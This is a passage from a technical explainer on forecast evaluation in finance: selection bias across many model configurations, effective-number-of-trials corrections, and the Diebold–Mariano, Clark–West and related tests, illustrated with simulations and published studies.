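So far the forecasts have been independent of one another. In practice ridge regression and lasso on the same inputs make very similar forecasts, and their loss differences rise and fall together. Suppose that all 48 configurations in one market have scores with a pairwise correlation of ρ. Each score then consists of a common part and a separate part:

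Zₖ = √ρ·F + √(1 − ρ)·εₖ

F raises or lowers every score equally, so choosing the best configuration gains nothing from it. Only the separate parts contribute to the bias, so the expected maximum shrinks from 2.23 to 2.23 × √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9 it is 0.71, and the winner's expected score in that market falls from +1.8% to −0.1%.

The effective number of configurations is the number of independent ones that would produce the same bias. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, estimates it from the correlation matrix of the scores. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁ to λ_K, are the variances of K uncorrelated combinations of the scores, and they add up to K. The formula is

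effective number = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² = K² / (sum of all squared correlations in the matrix)

If the configurations are independent, every eigenvalue is 1 and the formula gives K. If they are identical, one eigenvalue is K and the rest are zero, so the formula gives 1.

Take three configurations, two with scores correlated at 0.8 and one independent of both:

| | Ridge | Lasso | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
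| Ridge | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Lasso | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Random forest | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The eigenvalues are 1.8, 0.2 and 1. Their squares add up to 4.28, so the effective number of configurations is 9/4.28 = 2.1. The exact expected maximum of these three scores is 0.69, compared with 0.56 for two independent scores and 0.85 for three, so they are equivalent to about 2.4 independent configurations. The formula's estimate is slightly low here, and it can be much too low. For the 48 configurations correlated at 0.9, it gives 1.2, which would mean there had been almost no search, but their expected maximum of 0.71 is between the values for two and three independent configurations.

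Estimating the correlations adds another error. In a short test period, independent configurations appear somewhat correlated by chance, and the formula counts these correlations as duplication. With 100 independent strategies and 250 days, Nikolopoulos found that the ordinary correlation matrix gave an effective number of about 72 rather than 100. An estimator that shrinks the measured correlations towards zero almost eliminated the error.

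Any such adjustment requires the researcher to first count the options correctly. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) bases this count on what the researcher is free to select. Four prompts and three memory settings make 12 configurations, and running each five times gives 60 results. A researcher who compares five-run averages is choosing among 12 options, while one who reports the best single run is choosing among all 60. The same applies to a neural network trained from several random starting points. Abandoned attempts also count, as does the freedom to choose which markets to report.

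### Nikolopoulos's simulations

Nikolopoulos tested the theory on artificial, unpredictable returns. Each simulation covered 2,520 days, about ten years, and the strategies were independent. A strategy's score was its average return divided by its standard error. The simulated researcher picked the strategy with the largest absolute score, as if free to reverse a losing strategy, and then scored it on later data. These are the averages over 1,000 simulations for each number of strategies tried.

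| Strategies tried | Winner's score when chosen | Its score on later data | Winners that pass an ordinary 5% test when chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 40.2% |
| 100 | 2.79 | 0.82 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 0.80 | 100% |

Because the scores ignore the sign, a useless strategy averages 0.80 instead of zero. The winner's later scores stay at that level however many strategies are tested, so its apparent advantage disappears entirely. Searching in both directions also gives each strategy two chances to score well, so the best of 100 strategies scores about as high as the best of 200 would with one-sided scores.

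In a second experiment, 500 strategies fell into groups of near-copies. The winner's score averaged 1.57 with five groups, 2.54 with 50 groups, and 3.26 when all 500 strategies were independent. Predictions based on the effective number were within 4% of these results.

The formula did much worse when strategies within a group were only moderately correlated. With five groups and a correlation of 0.6 inside each, it predicted a winning score of 2.07, but the winning score averaged 2.91. With a single group correlated at 0.8, the prediction was 1.01 and the result was 2.07. Nikolopoulos therefore limits the theory to searches made up of tightly correlated groups. The mathematical argument also assumes a fixed number of strategies and a history that grows indefinitely, whereas machine-learning searches often involve many configurations and few days of data.

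The weakness matters for ordinary model tuning. In one simulation, 400 settings of XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, had an effective number of only 2.9, but the winner's score averaged 2.56, about what the best of 50 independent strategies would score, and 88% of the winners passed the ordinary test. Nikolopoulos attributes this to the models being flexible enough to fit accidents of the sample even when their forecasts are closely related. Turning forecasts into buy and sell signals can also widen a search. For 1,000 forecasts correlated at 0.9, acting only on the most extreme values raised the effective number from 1.2 to 3.3 and the winning score from 1.82 to 2.63.

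Gençay measured the same kind of duplication in searches by language models that proposed and revised trading strategies. About 100 attempts amounted to 6 to 8 independent ones by a measure based on eigenvalues, and to 10 to 32 by another. Gençay still used the full count to set the threshold for accepting a strategy, partly because adding near-copies could otherwise lower the threshold. The full count is also a sensible default for a table of forecasts. It generally overstates the bias when configurations are positively correlated, but the eigenvalue formula can badly understate it. Corrected tests such as White's Reality Check don't require a count of independent attempts, because they resample the loss differences with their correlations intact.

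### Selection bias, overfitting and leakage

A model can also do worse than expected on new data for reasons unrelated to the number of configurations. One is overfitting to noise in the training data, which can happen even when only one model is tried. The regression with ten useless coefficients and 1,000 training days would have an R² of about +1% on the training data and about −1% on new data. A researcher who tries only this model still gets an unbiased score from the test period.

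Leakage means that the inputs contain information from the future, such as a data revision published months later. Unlike selection bias, it continues to give a model an advantage in every historical period that contains the same mistake.

| Problem | Can it occur with one configuration? | What happens on a later historical test period? |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Yes | The training score disappears, and the test score is a fair estimate |
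| Selection bias | No | The winner falls back to its true accuracy |
| Leakage | Yes | The false advantage remains |

In Nikolopoulos's simulations, a strategy chosen as the best of 100 useless ones passed the ordinary 5% test in 99.3% of simulations on the data used to choose it, and in 5.5% on later data. A strategy with access to the next day's return passed in every simulation on both sets of data. A fresh test period therefore protects well against selection bias but does not protect against leakage. Detecting leakage requires checking when each input became available.

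Another experiment separated the effect of selection from that of overfitting. Nikolopoulos trained the models on one period, chose the winner on a second and tested it on a third. He then divided the winner's score in the second period by its score in the third, counting any third-period score below 0.5 as 0.5. The median ratio was 0.87 with one XGBoost setting and 3.31 with 50. For random forests, it rose from 0.85 to 2.65. The models had not trained on the second period and so could not have memorised it, which means the increase came from choosing among them.

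### When the configurations really do differ

Researchers search because some configurations are better than others, and in that case the winner's lead is partly real. Suppose the true R² values of the cells are normally distributed around −1% with a standard deviation of τ, and let s be the standard error of a score. On average, the share of the winner's lead over the typical cell that is real is

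τ² / (τ² + s²)

In the running example, s is 1.27%. If τ were 0.5%, about 13% of the lead would be real. The best of 240 cells would have a measured R² of +2.8%, but its true R² would average −0.5%. The search would have found a configuration that is better than a random pick but still loses to a forecast of zero. If τ were equal to s, half of the lead would be real.

In Xue's experiments, selection produced both real and apparent improvement. Xue compared 96 configurations of four kinds of neural network, chose the one with the lowest validation MSE and scored it on later data. On an artificial series, a randomly chosen configuration had an average validation MSE of 0.068 and a later MSE of 0.760. Choosing the best of 16 lowered the later MSE to 0.606, because the search removed some poor models. Choosing the best of all 96 lowered the validation MSE to 0.0375, but the later MSE rose slightly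 to 0.633.

On German electricity prices, the configuration that won the full search had an MSE of 0.284 on the validation data and 0.399 on later data. These gaps are larger than selection bias alone would produce, because the later data came from deliberately different conditions. In the German case, wind and solar output had grown sharply by the later period. The artificial series is still evidence that a wider search can keep improving the validation score after the real gains have stopped.

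### What happened to published predictors

Published predictors of stock returns are also the winners of a search by many researchers through much the same data. *Is Stock Return Predictability Spurious?* (Ferson, Sarkissian and Simin, 2003) examined 13 well-known regressions that forecast the American stock market. Eight had t-statistics above two, the usual sign of significance. In simulations, variables that change slowly, such as interest rates and dividend yields, were more likely to look significant by accident when expected returns also changed slowly, so a search can favour them. None of the 13 remained significant after adjustment for both this problem and a search over at most five variables. The paper did not conclude that returns are unpredictable, because the problem arises only if expected returns vary.

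A more direct check is to add new data. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, re-examined 29 newer variables from 26 papers, along with 17 older ones, using data up to the end of 2021. More than a third of the 29 were no longer significant even in the full sample, which included the years originally used to identify them. Half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample. A few still did reasonably well both in and out of sample.

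An earlier version, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, lists results for each variable with data up to 2020. Some variables appear twice, with different test set-ups. If one significant entry is enough for a variable to pass, nine of the 29 pass in the full sample, and three of those nine also have a significantly positive out-of-sample R². Six others pass only out of sample. The published version's summary is milder, so the count depends on the version and the threshold. Even if all 29 variables were useless, about three would pass a single test at the 10% level.

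Results for individual stocks look much better. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) built 29,315 ratios from company accounts by dividing one item, or its change, by another, with almost no economic reasoning. From each ratio they built the same kind of portfolio as in the foundation-model study, betting on the tenth of stocks at one extreme and against the tenth at the other. They kept ratios with t-statistics above two in the years that published studies had used, and compared them with 200 published predictors. After those years, the published predictors earned 53% of their original average return, and these ratios earned 51% of theirs.

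If all the ratios had been useless, about 1,300 of them would still have had t-statistics above 2 or below -2, and their later returns would have averaged zero. An earlier version of the study, *Does peer-reviewed theory help predict the cross-section of stock returns?*, reports a similar test that mined companies' ticker symbols instead of their accounts and found later returns close to zero. The choice of data to search mattered more than whether the researchers had a theory.

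The same version splits the fall in returns into luck in the original sample and a real decline afterwards, for example because investors started trading on the pattern, so selection bias may not explain the whole loss of roughly half. The surviving returns were weaker in portfolios that gave larger companies more weight, and much weaker after 2004. The published predictors came from papers dated 1973 to 2016, so the comparison may not apply to newer research.

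The two sets of results are compatible. Goyal and colleagues' market forecasts all concern one series of returns, where noise is large and true differences between predictors are small. Chen and colleagues' portfolios average over many stocks, which reduces the noise, and their result describes a large group of ratios that passed a moderate threshold. The single highest of 29,315 scores would normally owe far more to luck than the group's results do.

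A researcher with 48 configurations, five market indices and one year of test data is much closer to the first case. An economic explanation for feature set C would not change that, because published predictors also had such explanations, and their predictive power lasted only slightly better than that of ratios chosen by a computer.

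## Testing one forecast against one benchmark

Suppose a researcher had chosen feature set F and the neural network for Market 4 before the test period and had tried nothing else. The cell's out-of-sample R² of +2.6% would then be free of selection bias, but it could still be luck, because 250 daily returns are a noisy sample. The usual check is the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares the average loss difference with how much that average would normally vary from one test period to another.

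### From the loss difference to a p-value

Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, designed the test to work with almost any measure of error, including squared error. The forecast errors do not have to be normally distributed, and they can be correlated over time. The two forecasts' errors can also be correlated with each other, as they will be whenever both forecasts miss the same crash.

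The null hypothesis is that the two forecasts are equally accurate in the long run, so that E[dₜ] = 0. A researcher who wants to know whether the model is better tests this against the one-sided alternative E[dₜ] > 0. The statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(V/n)

where d̄ is the average loss difference over n dates and V is an estimate of its long-run variance:

V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

Here γ₀ is the variance of the daily loss difference and γⱼ is the covariance between loss differences j days apart. If the model's good days tend to come in runs, the covariances are positive, and 250 days contain less information than 250 independent observations would. If the covariances are zero, V is the ordinary variance and DM is an ordinary t-statistic. When the null hypothesis is true and the sample is large, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds 1.645 about 5% of the time.

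Diebold points out that a researcher can get the same result by regressing the loss difference on a constant, with standard errors that allow for autocorrelation. The main assumption is that the loss difference has a stable mean, variance and pattern of autocorrelation. The forecasting method doesn't matter, so the test also works for forecasts from surveys, market prices and undisclosed models.

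For the winning cell, d̄ is 0.026σ² and the daily standard deviation is 0.2005σ². The returns and forecasts are independent from day to day, so the covariances are zero and

DM = 0.026 / (0.2005/√250) = 0.026 / 0.0127 = 2.05

The one-sided p-value is 0.02, meaning that two equally accurate forecasts would produce a statistic at least this high in about 2% of test periods. The cell would pass at the 5% level if it were the only one tried, but it was the best of 240, and the p-value is not adjusted for that selection.

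In this example, the test is also stricter than its 5% level suggests. A useless configuration has an expected R² of −1%, which is worse than the benchmark, so it passes only if chance raises its score by at least 2.4 standard errors. About two of the 240 cells should pass this way, compared with 12 if every configuration were exactly as accurate as the benchmark. The difference matters most when the model contains the benchmark as a special case, which calls for a different test.

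### Forecasts several days ahead

Suppose a researcher forecasts the total return over the next five trading days, and makes a new forecast every trading day. Monday's forecast covers Tuesday to the following Monday, and Tuesday's covers Wednesday to the following Tuesday. The two periods share four days, so a crash on Thursday causes a large error in both forecasts. Forecasts made two trading days apart share three days, and those made five trading days apart share none.

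In general, the errors of an optimal forecast h days ahead can be correlated up to h − 1 days apart. As Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) explain in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, the original test therefore stops the sum at that point:

V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)

If the five-day forecasts change slowly, the loss differences have correlations of about 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 at lags of one to four days. These add up to 2, so V is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 times the ordinary variance, and the standard error is √5 = 2.24 times as large. A test statistic of 2.05 that ignores the overlap should therefore be 0.92. The 250 overlapping forecasts contain about as much information as 50 separate ones.

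The estimated covariances can be so negative that V falls below zero, and then the statistic can't be computed. In simulations of forecasts six steps ahead, Harvey and colleagues found that this happened over 40% of the time with eight forecasts, about 20% of the time with 16, and rarely with 64. Many programs keep V from becoming negative by giving the covariances weights that decline with the lag.

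Even one-step-ahead forecasts can have autocorrelated loss differences if one of the forecasts is poor. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, compare a simple regression forecast of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2%. When inflation stays far from 2% for years, the constant forecast's errors persist, which makes the loss differences autocorrelated. At short horizons the regression was more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. It can therefore be harder to show an advantage over a bad benchmark than over one that is nearly as accurate. With even stronger autocorrelation, the test starts to produce false positives.

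### Corrections for short test periods

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed the standard small-sample correction in 1997. It multiplies the statistic by a factor that depends on the number of forecasts and the horizon:

DM* = DM × √[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

The researcher then compares DM* with a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has slightly fatter tails than the normal distribution. For the winning cell, n = 250 and h = 1, so the factor is 0.998 and the p-value barely changes. For 200 forecasts made 20 days ahead, the factor is 0.90.

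A newer approach, fixed-smoothing asymptotics, deals more directly with the error in estimating V. The ordinary critical value of 1.645 treats V as if it were known exactly. Under the new approach, the researcher includes more covariances, with weights that fall steadily to zero at lag M, and uses a higher critical value to allow for the extra noise in V. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, give a formula for the one-sided 5% critical value, with b = M/n:

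1.6449 + 2.1859b + 0.3142b² − 0.3427b³

*ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) describes software that sets M to 1.3√n, rounded up. For 250 days this gives M = 21 and b = 0.084, so the one-sided critical value is 1.83 and the two-sided value is 2.21 instead of 1.96. If the new estimate of V left the winning cell's statistic at 2.05, the cell would pass the one-sided test but fail the two-sided one.

The correction matters more in short samples. Shin and Schor compare professional forecasts of US output growth with a no-change forecast over 40 quarters. A common version of the test gives a statistic of 2.24, which is significant at the two-sided 5% level. The fixed-smoothing version gives almost the same statistic, 2.26, but its critical value is about 2.64, so the difference is no longer significant.

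They also simulated a forecast of zero against an average of recent values, with the data constructed so that both were equally accurate. With 75 forecasts, a two-sided 5% test found a difference this often:

| Method | 1 step ahead | 12 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 4.7% | 16.0% |
| Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction | 4.2% | 10.8% |
| More covariances, ordinary critical value | 9.9% | 11.8% |
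| More covariances, fixed-smoothing critical value | 4.4% | 5.2% |

For forecasts one day ahead, the original test was already adequate, and including more covariances without raising the critical value made it worse. At 12 steps ahead, only the fixed-smoothing version had a rejection rate close to 5%. When Coroneo and Iacone applied the fixed-smoothing version to professional surveys of economic forecasts in the US and the euro area, part of the forecasters' apparent advantage over a random walk disappeared.

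### What one crash day can do

No correction for autocorrelation removes the influence of a single extreme day. Take σ = 1%, so that the daily loss difference in the running example has a standard deviation of about 0.2, and suppose the market falls 10% on one of the 250 days. A model that forecast −0.2% that morning has a loss difference of

2 × (−10) × (−0.2) − 0.2² = +3.96

and a model that forecast +0.2% has one of −4.04. Neither model foresaw a crash, but the day affects the total as much as a typical day would if it were 20 times larger. The next table replaces one ordinary day with this crash, first for a useless configuration with an average score and then for the winning cell.

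| Crash-day forecast | Useless configuration: R² | DM | Winning cell: R² | DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | −1.0% | −0.8 | +2.6% | 2.05 |
| −0.2% | +0.4% | 0.3 | +3.0% | 2.07 |
| +0.2% | −1.9% | −1.3 | +0.7% | 0.47 |

One forecast with the right sign on the crash day is enough to move the useless configuration ahead of the benchmark. The result still isn't significant, because the crash raises the estimated variance as well as the average. For the same reason, a forecast with the right sign that day makes the winning cell's result barely more significant, but one with the wrong sign makes it insignificant.

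Extreme days can also make the normal distribution a poor approximation of the test statistic's distribution. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, simulated loss differences with an average of zero and extremes frequent enough to make the variance infinite. When the extremes were split equally between positive and negative, the 5% test gave false positives 3% to 8% of the time. When nine in ten had the same sign, the rate reached 18% in moderately extreme cases and 71% in the worst. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 observations hardly helped.

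Squaring magnifies extreme values, so squared forecast errors can have infinite variance even if the errors themselves do not. But the loss difference is usually less extreme than either squared error. With a benchmark of zero, it equals 2rf − f², where r is the return and f is the model's forecast, so a crash affects it in proportion to the crash's size, not its square. Infinite variance is a greater risk if the model sometimes makes extreme forecasts, or if the target is volatility, which is calculated from squared returns.

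Frederiksen and colleagues also studied forecasts of the daily loss on the Korean won that should be exceeded 5% of the time. The ordinary test favoured one sophisticated model over all nine alternatives. When the critical values were instead derived from shorter stretches of the same data, the test did not show that simple forecasts from recent history were worse than the sophisticated ones.

The opposite problem arises when the test period contains no crash. A forecast that gives too narrow a range for possible losses may score better every day until a loss falls outside that range. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves that, when such misses are very rare, the Diebold–Mariano test can declare the narrower forecast better with near certainty even if it is not. For example, if the probability of a miss is 0.1% a day, 78% of 250-day test periods will contain none. When misses are this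 rare, no valid test has much chance of identifying the better forecast.

A chart of the cumulative loss difference shows whether a gain built up steadily or came from a few days. If the winning cell had the right sign on the crash day, that day would account for 3.96 of its total of 10.4, and the chart would show a jump. The researcher can also report the result without the largest days, as long as the full result stays in the table, because crashes are among the days being forecast.

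A second loss function helps in the same way. Under absolute error, the model that forecasts the right sign gains only 0.2 on the crash day, about twice a typical day's loss difference. If that model has the lower squared error but not the lower absolute error, a few large returns may be the reason. This isn't proof, because squared error also favors forecasts of the mean, while absolute error favors forecasts of the median.

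Results by subperiod show whether the advantage lasted. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that when the average loss difference changes over time, the ordinary test can overestimate the variance and miss real differences. A simple alternative, included in Shin and Schor's software, is to average the loss differences within, say, five blocks of 50 days and apply a t-test to the five averages. This requires no estimate of V but is less likely to detect a real advantage.

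The researcher should fix the training and test blocks in advance. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, report that searching for the most favourable date to split the data can raise a 5% false positive rate to more than 20%.

### Significance, size and profit

A statistically significant gain can still be small. The winning cell's 95% confidence interval runs from about +0.1% to +5.1%, so the data are consistent with both a negligible gain and one too large to be credible. The true value of −1% lies outside the interval because the researcher picked the best of 240 results, which chance had inflated.

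Making a good forecast smaller can increase its statistical significance while reducing its expected R². The skilled forecaster in the running example has an expected R² of +1% with a standard error of 1.27%, so the expected statistic is about 0.8. Dividing every forecast by ten reduces the expected R² to 0.19%, but it also reduces the standard error to 0.127%, so the expected statistic rises to 1.5.

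Trading profit is a separate matter again. Suppose a trader holds a position proportional to the forecast, so that profit is proportional to the average of rf. With a benchmark of zero,

average of rf = (d̄ + average of f²) / 2

A forecast with an R² of exactly zero therefore still makes money before costs, because its average f² is positive. With σ = 1% and forecasts of the usual size, a trader who holds one dollar for each 0.1% of forecast return earns 0.05 cents a day. But the forecasts change independently from day to day, so the trader must buy or sell about $1.13 of the asset each day. Costs of 0.05% of the amount traded would eliminate the profit. Even a model that beats the benchmark significantly can lose money after costs.

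### First among the models, behind a forecast of zero

The June 2026 study by Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin shows how much a ranking of models can differ from a test against the benchmark. The study compared 11 models on ten tasks, using two ways of calculating returns for each of five stocks: Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and Meta. The forecasts covered up to 20 trading days ahead, in ten windows between August 2024 and February 2026. Five of the models were not pretrained and were trained only on each stock's own history.

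Pretrained models had the lowest average error in eight of the ten tasks, and a neural network called iTransformer won the other two, both for Meta. A one-sided Diebold–Mariano test with the small-sample correction then compared selected models with a forecast of zero. Both the ranking and the test used absolute error rather than squared error.

| Stock | Winning model | Reduction in absolute error | p-value |
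|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | TimesFM-2.5 | −3.2% | 0.9999 |
| Amazon | Chronos | +8.6% | 0.0421 |
| Google | Moirai-2.0 | +22.9% | 0.0421 |
| JPMorgan | TimesFM-2.5 | −4.7% | 0.9999 |
| Meta | iTransformer | −5.2% | 0.9838 |

Only Chronos on Amazon and Moirai-2.0 on Google were significantly better than the zero forecast. On the other three stocks, the top-ranked model had a larger error than the zero forecast. This was possible because the ranking included only the 11 models, not the zero forecast. When there is little to predict, the top-ranked model tends to be the one whose forecasts add the least noise.

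Even the two significant results are weak evidence. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin did not adjust the p-values for the number of tests and describe the findings as exploratory. The 23% reduction in absolute error on Google is also suspiciously large. If every error shrank by that proportion, the out-of-sample R² would be about 40%, far too high to be credible for daily stock returns.

The published errors also cast doubt on the ranking itself. On Apple, TimesFM-2.5 ranked first with an average absolute error of 1.04 percentage points, compared with 1.21 for Chronos. But the study also reports that TimesFM-2.5 did 3.2% worse than the zero forecast and Chronos 0.7% better. These figures imply that the zero forecast's error was about 1.01 points in the comparison with TimesFM-2.5 and 1.22 in the comparison with Chronos. The zero forecast can have only one average error on a given set of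 dates, so the two models were probably not scored on the same days, and TimesFM-2.5 may have ranked first on Apple only because its days were calmer.

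## When the model contains the benchmark as a special case

A linear regression on past returns and trading volume forecasts a return of zero if its intercept and all its coefficients are zero. The two models are nested because the zero forecast is a special case of the regression. Most comparisons between a feature-based model and a simple benchmark involve nested models. A regression of stock returns on the dividend–price ratio contains the historical mean, and HAR with extra inputs contains HAR. A neural network contains the zero forecast if the weights and constant in its last layer can all be zero.

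Nesting causes two problems for the Diebold–Mariano test when the features are useless. First, errors in estimating their coefficients raise the larger model's MSE above the benchmark's. Second, as the training sample grows, the estimated coefficients approach zero and the two forecasts converge. The average loss difference and its standard error then both shrink towards zero, and their ratio, the test statistic, may not follow a normal distribution.

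### How useless coefficients shift the test

A regression with k useless coefficients, estimated on T training days, has an expected MSE that exceeds the benchmark's by about k/T times the variance of returns. In their paper on exchange rates, Clark and West simulated a regression with a constant and one useless predictor, estimated on 120 months of data. The zero forecast had a lower MSE than the regression in 90.3% of the 144-month test periods.

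Over n test days, this penalty moves the centre of the Diebold–Mariano statistic from zero to about

−½ √(kn/T)

With ten useless coefficients, 1,000 training days and 250 test days, the centre is −0.79, as in the running example. With 1,000 test days, it is −1.58. A longer test period makes the test stricter because it reduces the random variation in the average but leaves the penalty unchanged.

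The shape of the distribution can also change. The same or nearly the same estimated coefficients produce the forecasts for many days in a row, so their errors do not average out as independent errors would. The shape depends on the number of extra coefficients, the ratio of test days to training days, and whether the training window is rolling or expanding. In the extreme case, as Borup and Thyrsgaard (2017) note in *Statistical tests for equal predictive ability across multiple forecasting methods*, the standard error is zero once the estimation error has vanished. This can happen in practice with a lasso that drops every feature and has no intercept. Its forecast is then zero, the same as the benchmark's, so every loss difference is zero and the statistic is undefined.

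### The Clark–West adjustment

Let e = r − b be the benchmark's error and g = f − b the gap between the model's forecast and the benchmark's. The model's error is then e − g, and the loss difference is

d = e² − (e − g)² = 2eg − g²

As with a benchmark of zero, the product averages zero if the features add nothing, which leaves −g² as the penalty for estimating useless coefficients. Clark and West add it back:

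adjusted loss difference = d + (f − b)² = 2(r − b)(f − b)

With a benchmark forecast of zero, this changes the loss difference from 2rf − f² to 2rf. The researcher then tests the average adjusted loss difference as in a one-sided Diebold–Mariano test, with a critical value of 1.645 at the 5% level.

The adjusted average also has a direct interpretation. Suppose a forecaster moves only a fraction w of the way from the benchmark to the model. The MSE then falls by

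2w × (average of eg) − w² × (average of g²)

When w is small enough, the first term is larger in size than the second. A positive adjusted average therefore means that moving the benchmark forecast slightly towards the model's would have lowered the MSE, even if replacing it entirely would have raised the MSE. Econometricians then say that the benchmark does not encompass the model.

In the running example, the adjustment adds about 0.01σ² to each cell's average loss difference and barely changes the standard error. These three cells come from the table of results.

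| Cell | Out-of-sample R² | Diebold–Mariano | Clark–West |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, neural network, Market 4 | +2.6% | 2.05 | 2.85 |
| C, gradient boosting, Market 1 | +1.2% | 0.95 | 1.74 |
| A, ridge regression, Market 1 | −0.4% | −0.32 | 0.47 |

The second cell passes only after the adjustment, although its features are useless. Among all 240 cells, the adjustment raises the expected number of false rejections from about two to about 12, as a 5% test should give. But without the adjustment, the penalty would also make the test miss more real signals. If the true conditional mean has a standard deviation of 0.1σ, a forecaster who knows it would pass the adjusted test in about 47% of 250-day test periods and the unadjusted test in about 20%.

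Clark and West's simulations show a similar contrast. At a nominal 10% level, the median false-rejection rate was 8.0% for the adjusted test and 0.8% for the unadjusted one. The adjusted statistic is still not exactly normal in general. From tables of its distribution for up to 20 extra coefficients, Clark and West concluded that a critical value of 1.645 gives a false-rejection rate between about 1% and 5% for one-step forecasts with stable variance. They say they have no formal proof of this.

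A benchmark of zero makes the method easier to justify. If returns are unpredictable, the product rf averages zero for any forecast that uses only past data, including one from a random forest. But when the benchmark has estimated coefficients, Clark and West's analysis mainly covers linear regressions fitted by least squares.

### A real signal in a losing forecast

The Clark–West test checks whether the features carry any signal beyond the benchmark. A researcher who wants to use the forecasts also needs to know whether they are more accurate than the benchmark when estimation noise is included, and they may not be, even if the features carry signal.

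Suppose the true conditional mean varies from day to day with a variance of 0.005σ², so that a perfect forecast would have an out-of-sample R² of 0.5%. The fitted model's forecast equals this mean plus independent estimation noise with a variance of 0.01σ². The average of 2rf is 2 × 0.005σ² = 0.01σ², but the average of f² is 0.015σ². The expected loss difference is therefore −0.005σ², and the expected R² is −0.5%. In general, the expected R² is the variance of the true conditional mean minus the variance of the estimation noise, divided by σ².

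The outcome depends heavily on the amount of training data. The next table assumes the same signal, ten coefficients and a test period of 2,500 days (about ten years).

| Training days | Estimation noise | Expected R² | Expected Clark–West statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2% | −1.5% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1% | −0.5% | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 2.5 |
| 4,000 | 0.25% | +0.25% | 2.9 |

With 1,000 training days, the model would pass the Clark–West test in about 65% of such test periods, although a forecast of zero is more accurate on average. A pass is correct because the signal exists, and the researcher could exploit it by training on more data or shrinking the forecasts. Multiplying every forecast by one third would raise the expected R² from −0.5% to about +0.17%, but the researcher would have to estimate that fraction from earlier data.

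Clark and West found the same pattern in actual data. They forecast US economic growth for 80 quarters from 1985 to 2004. The benchmark used the previous quarter's growth, and the larger model added four past values of an index of economic activity. With rolling windows, the larger model had an MSE of 3.93 against the benchmark's 3.89, but its adjusted statistic was 2.07. The index contained useful information, but a forecaster would have done slightly better with the benchmark. For monthly stock returns, the larger model's MSE was 19.57 against 18.92, and the adjustment only cancelled this disadvantage. The adjusted statistic was 0.04, so there was no sign that the dividend–price ratio helped.

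Similarly, in their exchange-rate paper, forecasts based on interest-rate differences had a higher MSE than a forecast of no change for the yen, the pound and the Swiss franc, but after the adjustment the result for the franc was significant at the 5% level. This is evidence that the franc's exchange rate doesn't exactly follow a random walk, but it doesn't show that the regression forecasts it better than assuming no change.

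Applied papers often merge the two questions. *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?* (2025) uses the Clark–West test to establish whether a model with data on online discussions "significantly outperforms" a simpler one. Each model is estimated on only ten monthly observations, so the noise that the test removes could be very large, and the larger model could easily have a higher MSE than the simpler one even when the test result is significant. The paper also calculates out-of-sample R², which measures accuracy directly.

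*Ultimate Forward Rate Prediction and its Application to Bond Yield Forecasting* (2026) reports significance from the Clark–West test only where the out-of-sample R² is positive. In the example above with 1,000 training days and 2,500 test days, the losing model would pass in about 15% of test periods under this rule, instead of 65%. The rule would have no effect on the running example, because with 250 test days a cell already needs an R² of about +1.1% to pass the Clark–West test.

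### Comparing forecasts and comparing models

Diebold argues that much of the confusion comes from using a test of forecasts to compare models. A researcher who uses such a test to decide which of two models is correct must also consider what he calls "a minefield of assumptions" about whether the models are nested, how their coefficients were estimated, and how the training sample grows relative to the test period.

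He recommends comparing models on all the data. If two linear regressions are nested and their errors are normal, the ordinary F-test is best. It measures how much the extra features reduce the squared errors in the full sample. For other models, he points to criteria that reward fit and penalise the number of coefficients. Holding back a test period discards information. In the example with a signal worth 0.5% of the variance, an F-test on all 3,500 days would detect the signal about 84% of the time, compared with 65% for Clark–West on the 2,500 test days.

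This argument is strong for a single regression chosen in advance. It is less helpful when choosing among 48 configurations, because the choice would also bias the F-test, and random forests and neural networks have no simple equivalent of that test. Diebold accepts that out-of-sample comparisons are useful for learning how well forecasts performed in the past.

West (1996) provides the standard theory for comparing models through their forecasts. The null hypothesis is that the two models would be equally accurate if their coefficients had their population values, which estimation would reach with unlimited data. Since researchers have only estimates, West worked out how much estimation error adds to the uncertainty in the average loss difference. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024) explain in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* that this extra uncertainty becomes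 negligible either when the test period is very short relative to the training period or when researchers use the same loss function for fitting and scoring, as when they fit a regression by least squares and rank it by MSE.

West's result does not cover nested models. If the extra features are useless, their population coefficients are zero, and with those coefficients the two models make identical forecasts. The null hypothesis is then true however many useless features the larger model includes, even if estimating their coefficients makes its forecasts much worse.

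### Testing the whole forecasting method

Giacomini and White therefore proposed a different null hypothesis in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2003). They compare forecasting methods, and a method includes the model, how it is estimated and the training window. Ridge regression on the last 500 days and ridge regression on the last 1,000 days are two different methods, and one may be better.

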